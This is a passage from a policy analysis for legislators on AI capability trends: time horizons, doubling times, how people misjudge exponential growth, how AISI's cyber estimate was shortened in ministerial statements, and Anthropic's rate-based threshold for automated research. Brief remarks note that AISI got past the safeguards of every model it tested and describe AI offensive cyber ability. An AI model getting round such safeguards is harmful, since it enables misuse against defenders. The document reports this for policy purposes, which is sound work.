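Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible, but they find little agreement among experts about which is most likely and do not assign probabilities. Legislators can still test a bill by asking whether it would work in each scenario, but the scenarios don't help a committee that has time to prepare for only one or two decide which to choose.

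The report includes some forecasts with probabilities. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These figures are more useful to a legislator than a statement that experts disagree, because they show roughly how large the disagreement is and which development would change the forecasters' minds.

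The stall scenario assumes that abilities stay close to their 2025 level, so that in 2030 AI still works on tasks that take people hours. For software, the best models passed that level within a year. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level. Growth during 2026 fits the two faster paths better than the two slower ones, though one year is not enough to tell what will happen by 2030.

### How quickly its figures age

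Bengio, Clare and Prunkl pointed out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that people soon treat new abilities as normal, which makes it hard to judge accurately how fast those abilities are growing. Their example was the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which had risen from about 5% at the start of the year to about 25%.

To address this, they published Key Updates, shorter reports between the full editions. The first came out that month and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November 2025, covered safeguards and risk management, so it did little to update the capability trends.

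The 50% time horizon shows how quickly the full report fell behind. The February edition gives a figure of 2.5 hours for 2025.

| Date | Best 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| In the February 2026 edition | 2.5 hours |
| METR's results from January 2026 | 4.8 hours on the old task suite, 5.3 on the new one |
| Later in February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | about 40 hours |

The printed figure was about half the latest measured value on the day of publication, and by November it was one-sixteenth of the latest value by then. Some of the later rise comes from METR's change of tasks, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by a factor of about 1.6, but roughly tenfold growth remains after allowing for that.

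Most of this delay comes from the wait between editions, and only a small part from drafting and review. The second edition used evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old when it appeared. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 in two months. Both editions so far came out shortly before an international AI summit, and the next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If the third edition also comes out shortly before the summit, the newest evidence in the second will be about 18 months old by then. At the latest rate, the horizon would double five times in those 18 months, growing by a factor of 32.

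More frequent updates on capabilities would therefore help much more than faster drafting. But the updates seem to have stopped. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised its web page *Second key update* (2025) in June 2026, but the page still mentions only two updates. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a third, or of a date for the next full edition.

A newer UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, may fill part of the gap. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and it released its first report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. On its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel promises short briefs on fast-moving issues and another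 annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. The briefs could serve the same purpose as Key Updates if they included regular capability figures, but the panel has a much wider remit, from education to human rights, and the annual report will have the same problem with delay.

### Criticism and the writers' answers

In 2024, before the first full edition, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, credited the project with achieving a great deal in a short time. It also criticised the project's narrow scope, limited range of participants and short initial mandate.

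Bengio and colleagues have since narrowed the scope of their report further, despite the objections of Pouget and colleagues. The second edition drops subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the UN panel can cover the broader questions. This is a reasonable answer for readers who want to know the pace of progress, since a wider report would probably take longer to write and leave less room for capability trends.

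The second edition's reviewers include civil society groups from several continents, which partly answers the complaint about participation. They also include companies, which is more awkward because AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does but have a commercial interest in how the report describes them. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific consensus bodies draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. Bengio's process limits the companies' influence by leaving the final decision to the writers.

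The mandate lasted long enough for a second edition, but the third has no date, so a parliament cannot plan a regular review of its AI laws around the series.

United Nations University also recommends that such bodies make their findings directly usable for decisions without prescribing policy. The February edition is better at avoiding prescription than at being usable. Wide review makes it hard to dismiss as one institute's opinion, but probably also favours established figures over new ones that reviewers have had little time to examine. That may be why a seven-month doubling time remained in the text after faster estimates had appeared. The edition describes reviews of AI capabilities, including itself, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

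### Compared with one institute's report

AISI has better access to evidence than Bengio's team, because its trends report draws on the institute's private tests while the team works from published research. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about models that companies use internally and have not released, where an acceleration would appear first. Their deadline for evidence also fell just before AISI published its trends report in December 2025, so their synthesis could be out of date even on what a government institute was ready to make public.

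The synthesis is more independent of government than AISI, which is part of a UK ministry. Its writers come mostly from universities and research organisations, and they control the text. But it is less independent than its list of authors suggests. According to a press release from the International AI Safety Report, the UK government commissioned the work and AISI houses the secretariat. Ministers presumably have a say in whether there is another edition.

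The synthesis also draws on a much wider range of evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They cite studies in which developers finished certain tasks 20% to 30% faster with AI, as well as METR's trial, which found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with it. Capability tests cannot supply these facts, which affect how soon a new ability will matter in a particular country.

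For a legislator who needs the latest value of a trend, the organisation that measures it is the better source. The synthesis is more useful for finding out whether other researchers trust the measure and whether it applies to the language and economy the law will cover.

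## Choosing figures that show legislators the rate of change

Even an up-to-date figure is of little use to legislators who misread it, and people easily misread growth that keeps doubling. Psychologists have studied this mistake since the 1970s, and the COVID-19 pandemic prompted many more experiments. The studies used number series and epidemics rather than AI data, but their results can help evaluators decide which figures to publish and how to draw them.

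### How people judge growth

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct number, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it (Teichman and Zamir, 2022).

Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar described the error with a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. When a quantity grows as e^(bx), most people extend it as if b were about a fifth of its true value when they see numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they see a graph. One series in the paper runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975 and should reach 22,026 in 1980. By this formula, someone shown the numbers would guess about 400 for 1980, and someone shown a graph would guess about 180.

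People remember even past exponential growth as roughly linear. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked participants to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that the guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. A legislator who has followed AI news for years may misremember AI progress in the same way, so a briefing should print the old values next to the new one.

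Schonger and Sele (2020) ran the most useful experiment for choosing a figure, reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. They told 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections. Some students learned that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to say how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. The students were not supposed to use calculators.

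| Description of growth | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Students answered more accurately when they saw doubling times instead of growth rates, and when they were asked about time instead of size. This was also true when they estimated the benefit of slowing the disease. The median student who saw growth rates thought that slower growth would prevent 8,600 cases in 30 days, when the true figure was about 985,000. The median student who saw doubling times and was asked how much time the country would gain gave the correct answer, 50 days.

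The 30 days in the experiment contain ten doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, ten doublings of the time horizon take three years. A legislator who made the median student's mistake would expect a one-hour horizon to grow to about 260 hours, but steady growth would take it past 1,000. Over a single year, the mistake is likely to be much smaller. Schonger and Sele also asked about a slower outbreak that doubled every eight days, or nearly four times in the month. The median answer from students who saw the doubling time was 15,000 cases, slightly above the correct 13,000. So "doubles every few months" probably gives readers a fair idea of the next year, but for longer periods the evaluators should do the multiplication themselves.

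Warning legislators that growth is exponential would not be enough. Of the students asked to estimate case numbers from growth rates, 83% believed that other people would guess too low, and most of that group then guessed too low themselves. More education doesn't reliably help either, since *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found the same error in people with advanced training in mathematics.

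The students knew the growth rate and had no reason to think it would change, so Schonger and Sele were testing only mental arithmetic. Legislators have staff who can do the arithmetic, and their harder problem is to decide whether AI progress will continue at the same pace. A better presentation can stop them from underestimating what steady growth would lead to, but it doesn't help them judge whether growth will be steady.

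### Which scale to put on the chart

METR and AISI both plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal multiples, not equal amounts as on a linear scale. The choice is awkward because many people misread logarithmic charts.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's coronavirus deaths up to mid-April 2020, half of them on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They then asked in which of two neighbouring weeks deaths had risen more. In the linear group 84% answered correctly, but in the logarithmic group only 41% did, which is worse than guessing (*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, a 2020 blog post by the same team). Both groups were about equally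 confident in their answers.

The linear group also made better predictions. On average, it expected 63,429 deaths a week later and the logarithmic group expected 71,250, while the true number was 54,256. But deaths in the US were no longer growing exponentially by then, so anyone who extended the linear chart in a straight line would have come fairly close. The best time horizons are still growing exponentially, so extending a linear chart of them the same way gives an answer far too low.

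Experiments with truly exponential growth favour the logarithmic scale for predictions. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), a study of 122 people, found that when the growth rate was around 31%, they predicted more accurately on a logarithmic chart. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that its 521 participants also underestimated growth less on a logarithmic scale. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, 2023) helps to reconcile these results with those of Romano's team. According to the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, people in that experiment made more mistakes in describing a logarithmic chart, but the linear one misled them about future growth. A short maths lesson reduced both problems.

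Whether the scale changes which policies people support is much less clear. Romano and colleagues say it does, but support for closing businesses or for a tax to pay for masks was practically the same in their two groups. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the chart, which itself depended on the scale. In Canada, Sevi and colleagues found no effect on support for confinement (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, 2020). But Ryan and Evers found that people who saw logarithmic charts considered the disease less dangerous and were less willing to support measures against it (*Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, 2020).

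A practical reason to keep the logarithmic scale for AI is that a linear one hides the differences between older models. AISI's chart of cyber horizons runs from 6 minutes to 4 days. On a linear axis ten centimetres high, the 16-minute horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be less than a millimetre above zero, and every older model would be just as hard to tell from zero. The chart would seem to show no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even if the doubling time had never changed. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, Sonnet 4.5 is about a centimetre and a half up, and a reader can compare its distance from earlier models with its distance from later ones.

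A logarithmic chart needs clear labels and a few printed values, though. The one in Romano's experiment had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, and when a reader of the blog post objected, the team agreed that a different logarithmic chart might have done better. A chart for legislators could label its lines "1 minute", "1 hour", "1 day" and "1 week", state that each step up the axis multiplies the length, and print three or four dated values underneath. With those values, readers could answer the question that Romano's logarithmic group got wrong, because they would see that a horizon went from 1 hour to 4 and then from 4 hours to 16 without having to work out the amounts from the slope. The margins of error also need numbers, because a range from 5 to 66 hours looks only moderately wide on a logarithmic axis.

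### Comparing the measures

Evaluators publish at least seven kinds of figure on AI progress, and none of them is good at everything a legislator needs.

| Measure | Does a lay reader grasp it? | Does it show speed? | Does it survive saturation? | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate by difficulty tier | Yes | Roughly | No | A rise from 10% to 50% looks like five times the ability |
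| Score relative to experts | Only apparently | Poorly | No | "60% better" sounds like doing the expert's job better |
| Time horizon | With an example | Yes, if there are two dates | Only if evaluators add longer tasks | Sounds like the time an AI can work alone |
| Doubling time | Yes, for about a year ahead | Yes | Only if evaluators add longer tasks | Easily loses its unit, and sounds like a forecast |
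| Capability index | No | Yes | For longer than a single test | Points look like percentages |
| Lag in months | Yes | Only for the spread of abilities | Partly | A steady lag can hide a widening gap |
| First-time milestone | Yes | Only as a dated list | Yes, if harder goals remain | One success looks like a routine ability |

The doubling time is the only one of these figures that gives the speed in a single number, but it leaves out the level. A doubling time of five months could describe models going from two-minute tasks to four-minute ones or from two-day tasks to four-day ones, and a legislator is unlikely to treat those two cases alike. The time horizon gives the level, and two horizons with their dates, such as 1 hour last January and 5 hours this January, show both the level and the speed, even to a reader who doesn't know what a doubling time is. The pair is therefore the best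 headline, with the doubling time as a summary.

Milestones are the easiest to understand and remember. A minister can explain to a colleague that in April 2026 a model completed a simulated attack on a company network for the first time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI thinks human experts would need about 20 hours for that attack. But the milestone makes gradual progress look like a leap. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already averaged 16 of the attack's 32 steps. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in only three of ten attempts. A list of milestones would miss the newer version's rise to six in ten because it was not a first. The time between two milestones also depends on how much harder the evaluators made the second goal.

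A lag is easier to picture when evaluators name the models. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on AISI's narrower cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On AISI's cyber ranges, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months, so by its own measurements open-weight models are catching up. The lag is probably the most useful figure for legislators writing a law on open-weight models.

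Success rates and scores relative to experts work better as supporting detail because both have ceilings. A capability index is a useful check on the other trends, but index points are too abstract for a headline figure.

Timmers and Wagenaar suggest showing growth as a falling series instead, such as the litres of petrol a dollar buys as a measure of rising prices. They found that people judge falling series far better than rising ones, and about a quarter of their participants extended falling number series correctly. The closest equivalent for AI is the cost of a successful attempt, which AISI already reports for its Zero Energy range.

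### How AISI's estimate lost its conditions

The wording of a figure matters as much as the choice of measure. In its May 2026 post on cyber capability, AISI explains how to read a time horizon. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow suite. The estimate that the length of such tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 depends on the same conditions.

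By then a shorter version of the result had been circulating for a month. On 15 April, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders about Anthropic's new model. In Kendall and Jarvis (2026), *AI cyber threats*, they said that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously", and attributed this to AISI. They gave no success rate, task length, token limit or starting date, and the sentence doesn't mention cyber security, although the rest of the letter is about it.

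The doubling time differs too. Capabilities that double every four months grow 8-fold in a year, while those that double every 4.7 months grow 5.9-fold. Kendall and Jarvis may have had a newer internal estimate that included Claude Mythos Preview, but AISI's May post gives no four-month figure for cyber tasks and says it is unclear whether the latest models belong to a faster trend.

The short version spread quickly. Computer Weekly repeated it and attributed it to AISI. The trade body techUK credited it to AISI's "latest report" in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, though the institute's trends report gives eight months. A security adviser quoted by IT Security Guru (2026) took it to mean that abilities "in cyber offence" were growing twice as fast as a few months earlier, and told businesses that their time to prepare was running out. In a paper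 urging American policymakers to act, the think tank IAPS wrote that the capabilities were unlikely to plateau, then cited the short version as the UK government's assessment.

AISI's own post included the details journalists needed to report the trend better, and some used them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* kept the success rate, the token limit and AISI's doubts about the latest models. The Decoder kept the doubts but wrote that "cyber capabilities" were doubling. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* kept the task length but reported that newer models had doubled it in just 4.7 months, which presents a rate measured over more than a year as a single event.

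In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament a much fuller version in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He said tests published in May showed that the length of cyber tasks models could "reliably complete" had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models were well above that trend.

| Version | What doubles | Success rate | Token limit | Starting date | Human times |
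|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Length of cyber tasks | 80% | 2.5 million | Late 2024 | Yes |
| Kendall and Jarvis | "Capabilities" | – | – | – | – |
| IAPS | "Capabilities" | – | – | – | – |
| Help Net Security | Cyber time horizon | 80% | 2.5 million | Late 2024 | Yes |
| Narayan | Length of cyber tasks | "Reliably" | – | Late 2024 | – |

Leaving out the unit does the most damage. A reader who learns that capabilities are doubling could reasonably think that models succeed twice as often, find twice as many weaknesses or do twice as much harm. AISI measured none of these, and a success rate of 50% can double only once. AISI is partly responsible for the omission, because the summary of its trends report had already shortened the finding to "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months".

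Without the starting dates, readers also can't see that AISI fitted the newer estimate only to recent models. The adviser who says "twice the pace" is attributing the whole difference to a change in AI.

Some of the missing conditions would have made the result more worrying. The token limit, for example, makes recent growth look slower than it was. Others would have made it less worrying. The tasks are self-contained exercises that cover only part of a real attack, and a model that completes 80% of them fails one in five, which is more often than most people would expect from the word "reliably".

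None of this did much harm in the ministers' letter. Kendall and Jarvis wanted company boards to discuss cyber risk, install updates and keep backups, which is sensible advice whether the doubling time is four months or eight. The short version is a problem when someone uses it for a purpose that depends on the number, such as predicting when an ability will arrive or arguing about whether progress has sped up.

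### What a published doubling time should include

Another security study shows how little a doubling time tells a reader on its own. Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten professional security experts and found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This result and the one in the ministers' letter could both be right, because Lyptus used different tasks, a 50% success rate and an earlier starting date. But a legislator who saw only "every four months" in the letter and "every six months" in the headline might conclude that the experts disagree.

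These facts are the minimum a reader needs to interpret a doubling time or compare it with another:

- what doubles, in a unit the reader can picture
- what kind of tasks the models did, and what those tasks leave out
- how often a model has to succeed
- how much computing each model could use, and whether more would change the pace
- whether the human times are measurements or estimates
- the dates at which the trend starts and ends
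- the level that a named model had reached by a given date
- the range of plausible values, and whether the newest models fit the trend

A doubling time makes sense only while growth is exponential. *On COVID-19 Modelling* asks the media always to point this out, and any AI briefing that gives a doubling time should include the same warning.

Here is how AISI's result could look in a paragraph for a legislator:

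In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the length of cyber task that the best AI models could complete doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Length means the time a human expert would need, which the institute measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. A model counted as able to complete a task if it was likely to succeed four times out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do tasks of about 16 minutes. The tasks were self-contained exercises, not attacks on defended networks. Each model could use only 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, and with a much higher limit recent growth was about 60% faster. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models from April 2026 were well above the trend, but the tests were too easy to measure how far above. If growth stayed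 exponential at the earlier pace, the length would quadruple in about nine months, though the tests cannot show whether it will.

The sentence about quadrupling follows Schonger and Sele's finding that people do better when asked about time, and it states the result so that readers don't have to multiply.

A minister answering a question in Parliament has no time for a paragraph. The range and the source of the human times can be cut first, because omitting them makes the figure look more certain than it is but doesn't change what it measures. The unit, field, success rate and dates should stay, and fit in one sentence: "In UK government tests, the length of self-contained cyber tasks that the best AI models complete 80% of the time doubled about every five months from late 2024 to early 2026."

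## Using a trend to time legislation

A minister who tells Parliament that task lengths are doubling every five months can expect to be asked how much time that leaves. The answer is a lead time, which is the number of months until models reach a level that matters to a law if they keep improving at that pace.

### From a growth rate to a lead time

The calculation takes one line:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

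Suppose the best models have a one-hour horizon when legislators draft a bill, and the bill stops making sense once that horizon reaches 40 hours, a full work week. The horizon would have to double about 5.3 times to get there, since log₂(40) ≈ 5.3.

Whether that leaves enough time depends on the legislature. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about 12 months later, in January 2026. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply 51 months later, in August 2025. The table shows when the 40-hour horizon would arrive for a law moving at each speed.

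| Doubling time | Lead time from 1 hour to 40 | If the law takes 12 months | If the law takes 51 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 43 months | 31 months after it starts | 8 months before it starts |
| 4.7 months | 25 months | 13 months after | 26 months before |
| 3.6 months | 19 months | 7 months after | 32 months before |

At all three rates, only the fast law is in time. EU legislators ran into this timing problem. The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this more urgent.

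For distant targets, an error in the doubling time affects the lead time more than an error in the current horizon. The lead time halves if the true doubling time is half the published figure, but grows by only one doubling time if the true horizon is half the published figure, however distant the target. The exact target also matters less when growth is fast. At 3.6 months per doubling, committee members who disagree about whether trouble starts at 40 hours or 80 will get lead times that differ by 3.6 months.

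In one past case, this method would have been off by about a year. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and METR's doubling time was then about seven months. At that rate, models would reach a 40-hour horizon in 31 months, in November 2027. They reached roughly that level by November 2026. METR changed its tasks twice in between, so the comparison is inexact, but a legislator who had relied on the calculation would have had over a third less time than expected.

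### Why a lead time is not a forecast

Extending a trend shows only what happens if the pace holds. If the task length keeps doubling every 4.7 months, for example, it will go from one hour to 40 in 25 months. A forecast would also include the probability that the pace holds, which AISI doesn't provide. It asks readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast and concludes that "uncertainties remain about the trajectory". In an appendix, it warns that test results may not carry over to real use, where cost, delays and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems also matter. Legislators who rely on the trend could therefore be wrong about both the date and what AI will do in practice by then.

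A committee can still use the projection by working backwards from the date a law would be needed. If a law takes 12 months and the lead time is 19, the committee has to introduce its bill within seven months. If the lead time turns out to be 43 months, the law will start at least two years before anyone needs it, and its details may no longer fit the technology when they are needed. Parliament could reduce that risk by passing the powers early and delaying their use. UK Acts often let ministers choose when particular provisions begin, and Parliament could tie that choice to a measured capability level instead of an estimated date.

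### The adaptation buffer

Legislators have a little more time to pass a law about misuse than the frontier trend suggests, because a new ability does not reach everyone at once. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about or anticipate an ability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. During this time, governments can strengthen their rules and defenders can prepare.

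The buffer is temporary because the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, which lets more developers build one. AISI considers it very difficult to ensure that all of them add good safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the abilities from spreading.

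How long legislators have to act depends on when the buffer starts. *Helen Toner*, a podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, starts it at the first demonstration of the ability. AISI's version can start earlier because it includes anticipation, which a trend makes possible. If legislators wait for a demonstration, they have roughly as long as open-weight models lag the frontier, which AISI put at four to eight months. Even SB 53 took longer than that. If they act on METR's latest trend when the best time horizon is one hour, they have 19 months until frontier models reach 40 hours, plus the lag, for a total of 23 to 27 months.

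The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests. A general index of benchmarks gave four months, and METR's time horizons gave an upper limit of eight. AISI suggests the results may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. If the second explanation is right, the buffer for long cyber attacks may be nearer eight months. But AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a skilled attacker may be able to misuse a closed model much sooner, without waiting for an open one.

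In its paper on Claude Mythos Preview, the American think tank IAPS used an estimated seven-month lag to project that Chinese models could match Claude Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos by November, or sooner. AISI's July comparison allows a partial check. China's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 on the narrower cyber tasks three months earlier than projected, but did not match it on the cyber ranges. Even over a few months, the accuracy of a projection can depend on which test is used.

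In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately created a short buffer by giving Mythos Preview only to selected companies, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) describes Anthropic's June release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that pass certain cyber requests to another model. The selected companies therefore had about two months before the public got a similar model, and they had exclusive access to the full cyber abilities for longer.

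Two months is a short time for the people who have to install the patches. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw fully, according to Verizon data cited by the law firm Clyde & Co. IAPS reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and a working attack on it fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. In one survey of 150 operators of industrial systems, only 15% installed patches at least monthly. The makers of such systems also appear to have been outside Anthropic's programme, so a hospital or water company may get little benefit from a buffer that a large software firm can use well.

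### What governments have done with the figures

Officials have often cited AISI's results in 2026, but a citation does not show that the results changed a decision. One way to check is to ask whether officials would have decided differently with a different figure.

By that test, the doubling time mattered little in the ministers' open letter of April 2026, because the letter's advice was sensible at either rate. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to "plan accordingly" for rapid increases in AI capabilities, but wrote that the steps were the same ones the government recommends against traditional cyber threats. The figure may still have persuaded some boards to act sooner.

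The figure did not prompt the legislation in the letter either, because the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already going through Parliament. Clyde & Co notes that the King's Speech in May reconfirmed the bill. AISI's findings could have affected the priority ministers gave it.

techUK reports that Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar case in a separate letter published in the Financial Times at the same time, pointing to the accelerating pace of change and urging organisations to raise their basic standards of security. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, with links to AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, the ministers' letter and the Centre's post on preparing for frontier AI. Black promised to contact them again to check their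 progress and see where they needed to do more. A follow-up from a regulator is a more concrete consequence than general advice, though the AISI evaluation concerns one model rather than a trend.

Jarvis also relied on that evaluation a week after the open letter, in the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). Officials probably act more readily on a result about a named model because it gives them something to respond to that week. In September, Narayan told Parliament about the trend itself, describing how fast the length of cyber tasks had been growing. This gave members better information for planning but was not itself a change of policy.

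To produce such evidence in the United States, IAPS recommended increasing funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and creating a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to track incidents. The bureau would fill an important gap by letting legislators see whether attacks increase as test scores do.

### A rule triggered by a rate

The clearest way to make a decision depend on a trend is to write the rate into a rule. Anthropic has done this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up progress. For the speed-up to count:

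- Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate.
- The normal rate is whichever is faster: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, or the best pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

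Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing and better methods normally improve training ninefold in a year, so at double the rate they would improve it 81-fold. A time horizon would double in half the usual time. Anthropic clarified the wording in April because readers could have thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach (Anthropic, 2026).

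The threshold proved hard to apply. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was less confident than before that the speedup was below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators.

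METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's later study of Anthropic that the company had crossed it.

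Four days later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

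Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs for threats. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, some of which it had launched by April, and to publish its progress for outside review. It recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry, such as security against the best-resourced states, but says it cannot commit to those on its own.

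### What the rule needs from measurement

No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in November was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If later estimates have proportionally similar margins, a regulator who had to show that the whole interval was above two would have to wait for an estimate of about 2.5. One who could act as soon as the interval included two could do so at about 1.4. A law would therefore have to state the burden of proof as well as the threshold.

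Measurement also takes time. Suppose the doubling time for the best horizon falls from eight months to four. After eight months, the horizon has quadrupled instead of doubling. A new model is then only a factor of two above the old trend, which is about the usual margin of error for one model, so the change would be hard to detect any earlier. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it identified a past acceleration only after it happened. Letting the rule apply to an expected speed-up avoids this delay, but outsiders then have to judge forecasts. Zinner notes that METR's list of material it could not publish includes forecasts for future models.

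The tasks and the starting date also have to stay fixed. METR's revision of the doubling time from about 210 days to 131 made growth look 1.6 times as fast, mostly because METR had changed both. The fall from eight months to four in the ministers' letter would have exactly met a rule triggered when the growth rate doubles. A rule that doesn't fix the tasks and starting date could come into force because evaluators had improved their tests.

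Establishing what caused a speed-up is harder still. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine them. So even a regulator with full access to the evidence might not know whether AI, extra staff or more computing had caused the speed-up.

### Whether to put one into law

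The best reason for a rate rule is that a change in the pace of progress changes every other timetable. If the doubling time halves, so does every lead time, and a legislature that thought it had 43 months has about 21. A rate rule also doesn't date as quickly as a rule tied to a fixed level of ability, because a doubling of the pace is an important warning whatever level the models have reached.

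A rule that compares each developer with its own past can single out the wrong one. For example, if one developer's yearly gain rose from 5 index points to 10 while another's stayed at 14, only the slower developer would trigger the rule. An industry-wide baseline would avoid this, but it could hide a sharp acceleration at one developer.

A rule based on expectations also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A developer that makes careful forecasts and shares them may take on new duties, while a competitor that makes none can say it expects nothing unusual. This matters more for a law with costly penalties than for a voluntary policy. A rate of general progress also does not identify the specific danger, so it gives a regulator little basis for choosing between, say, cyber and biological safeguards.

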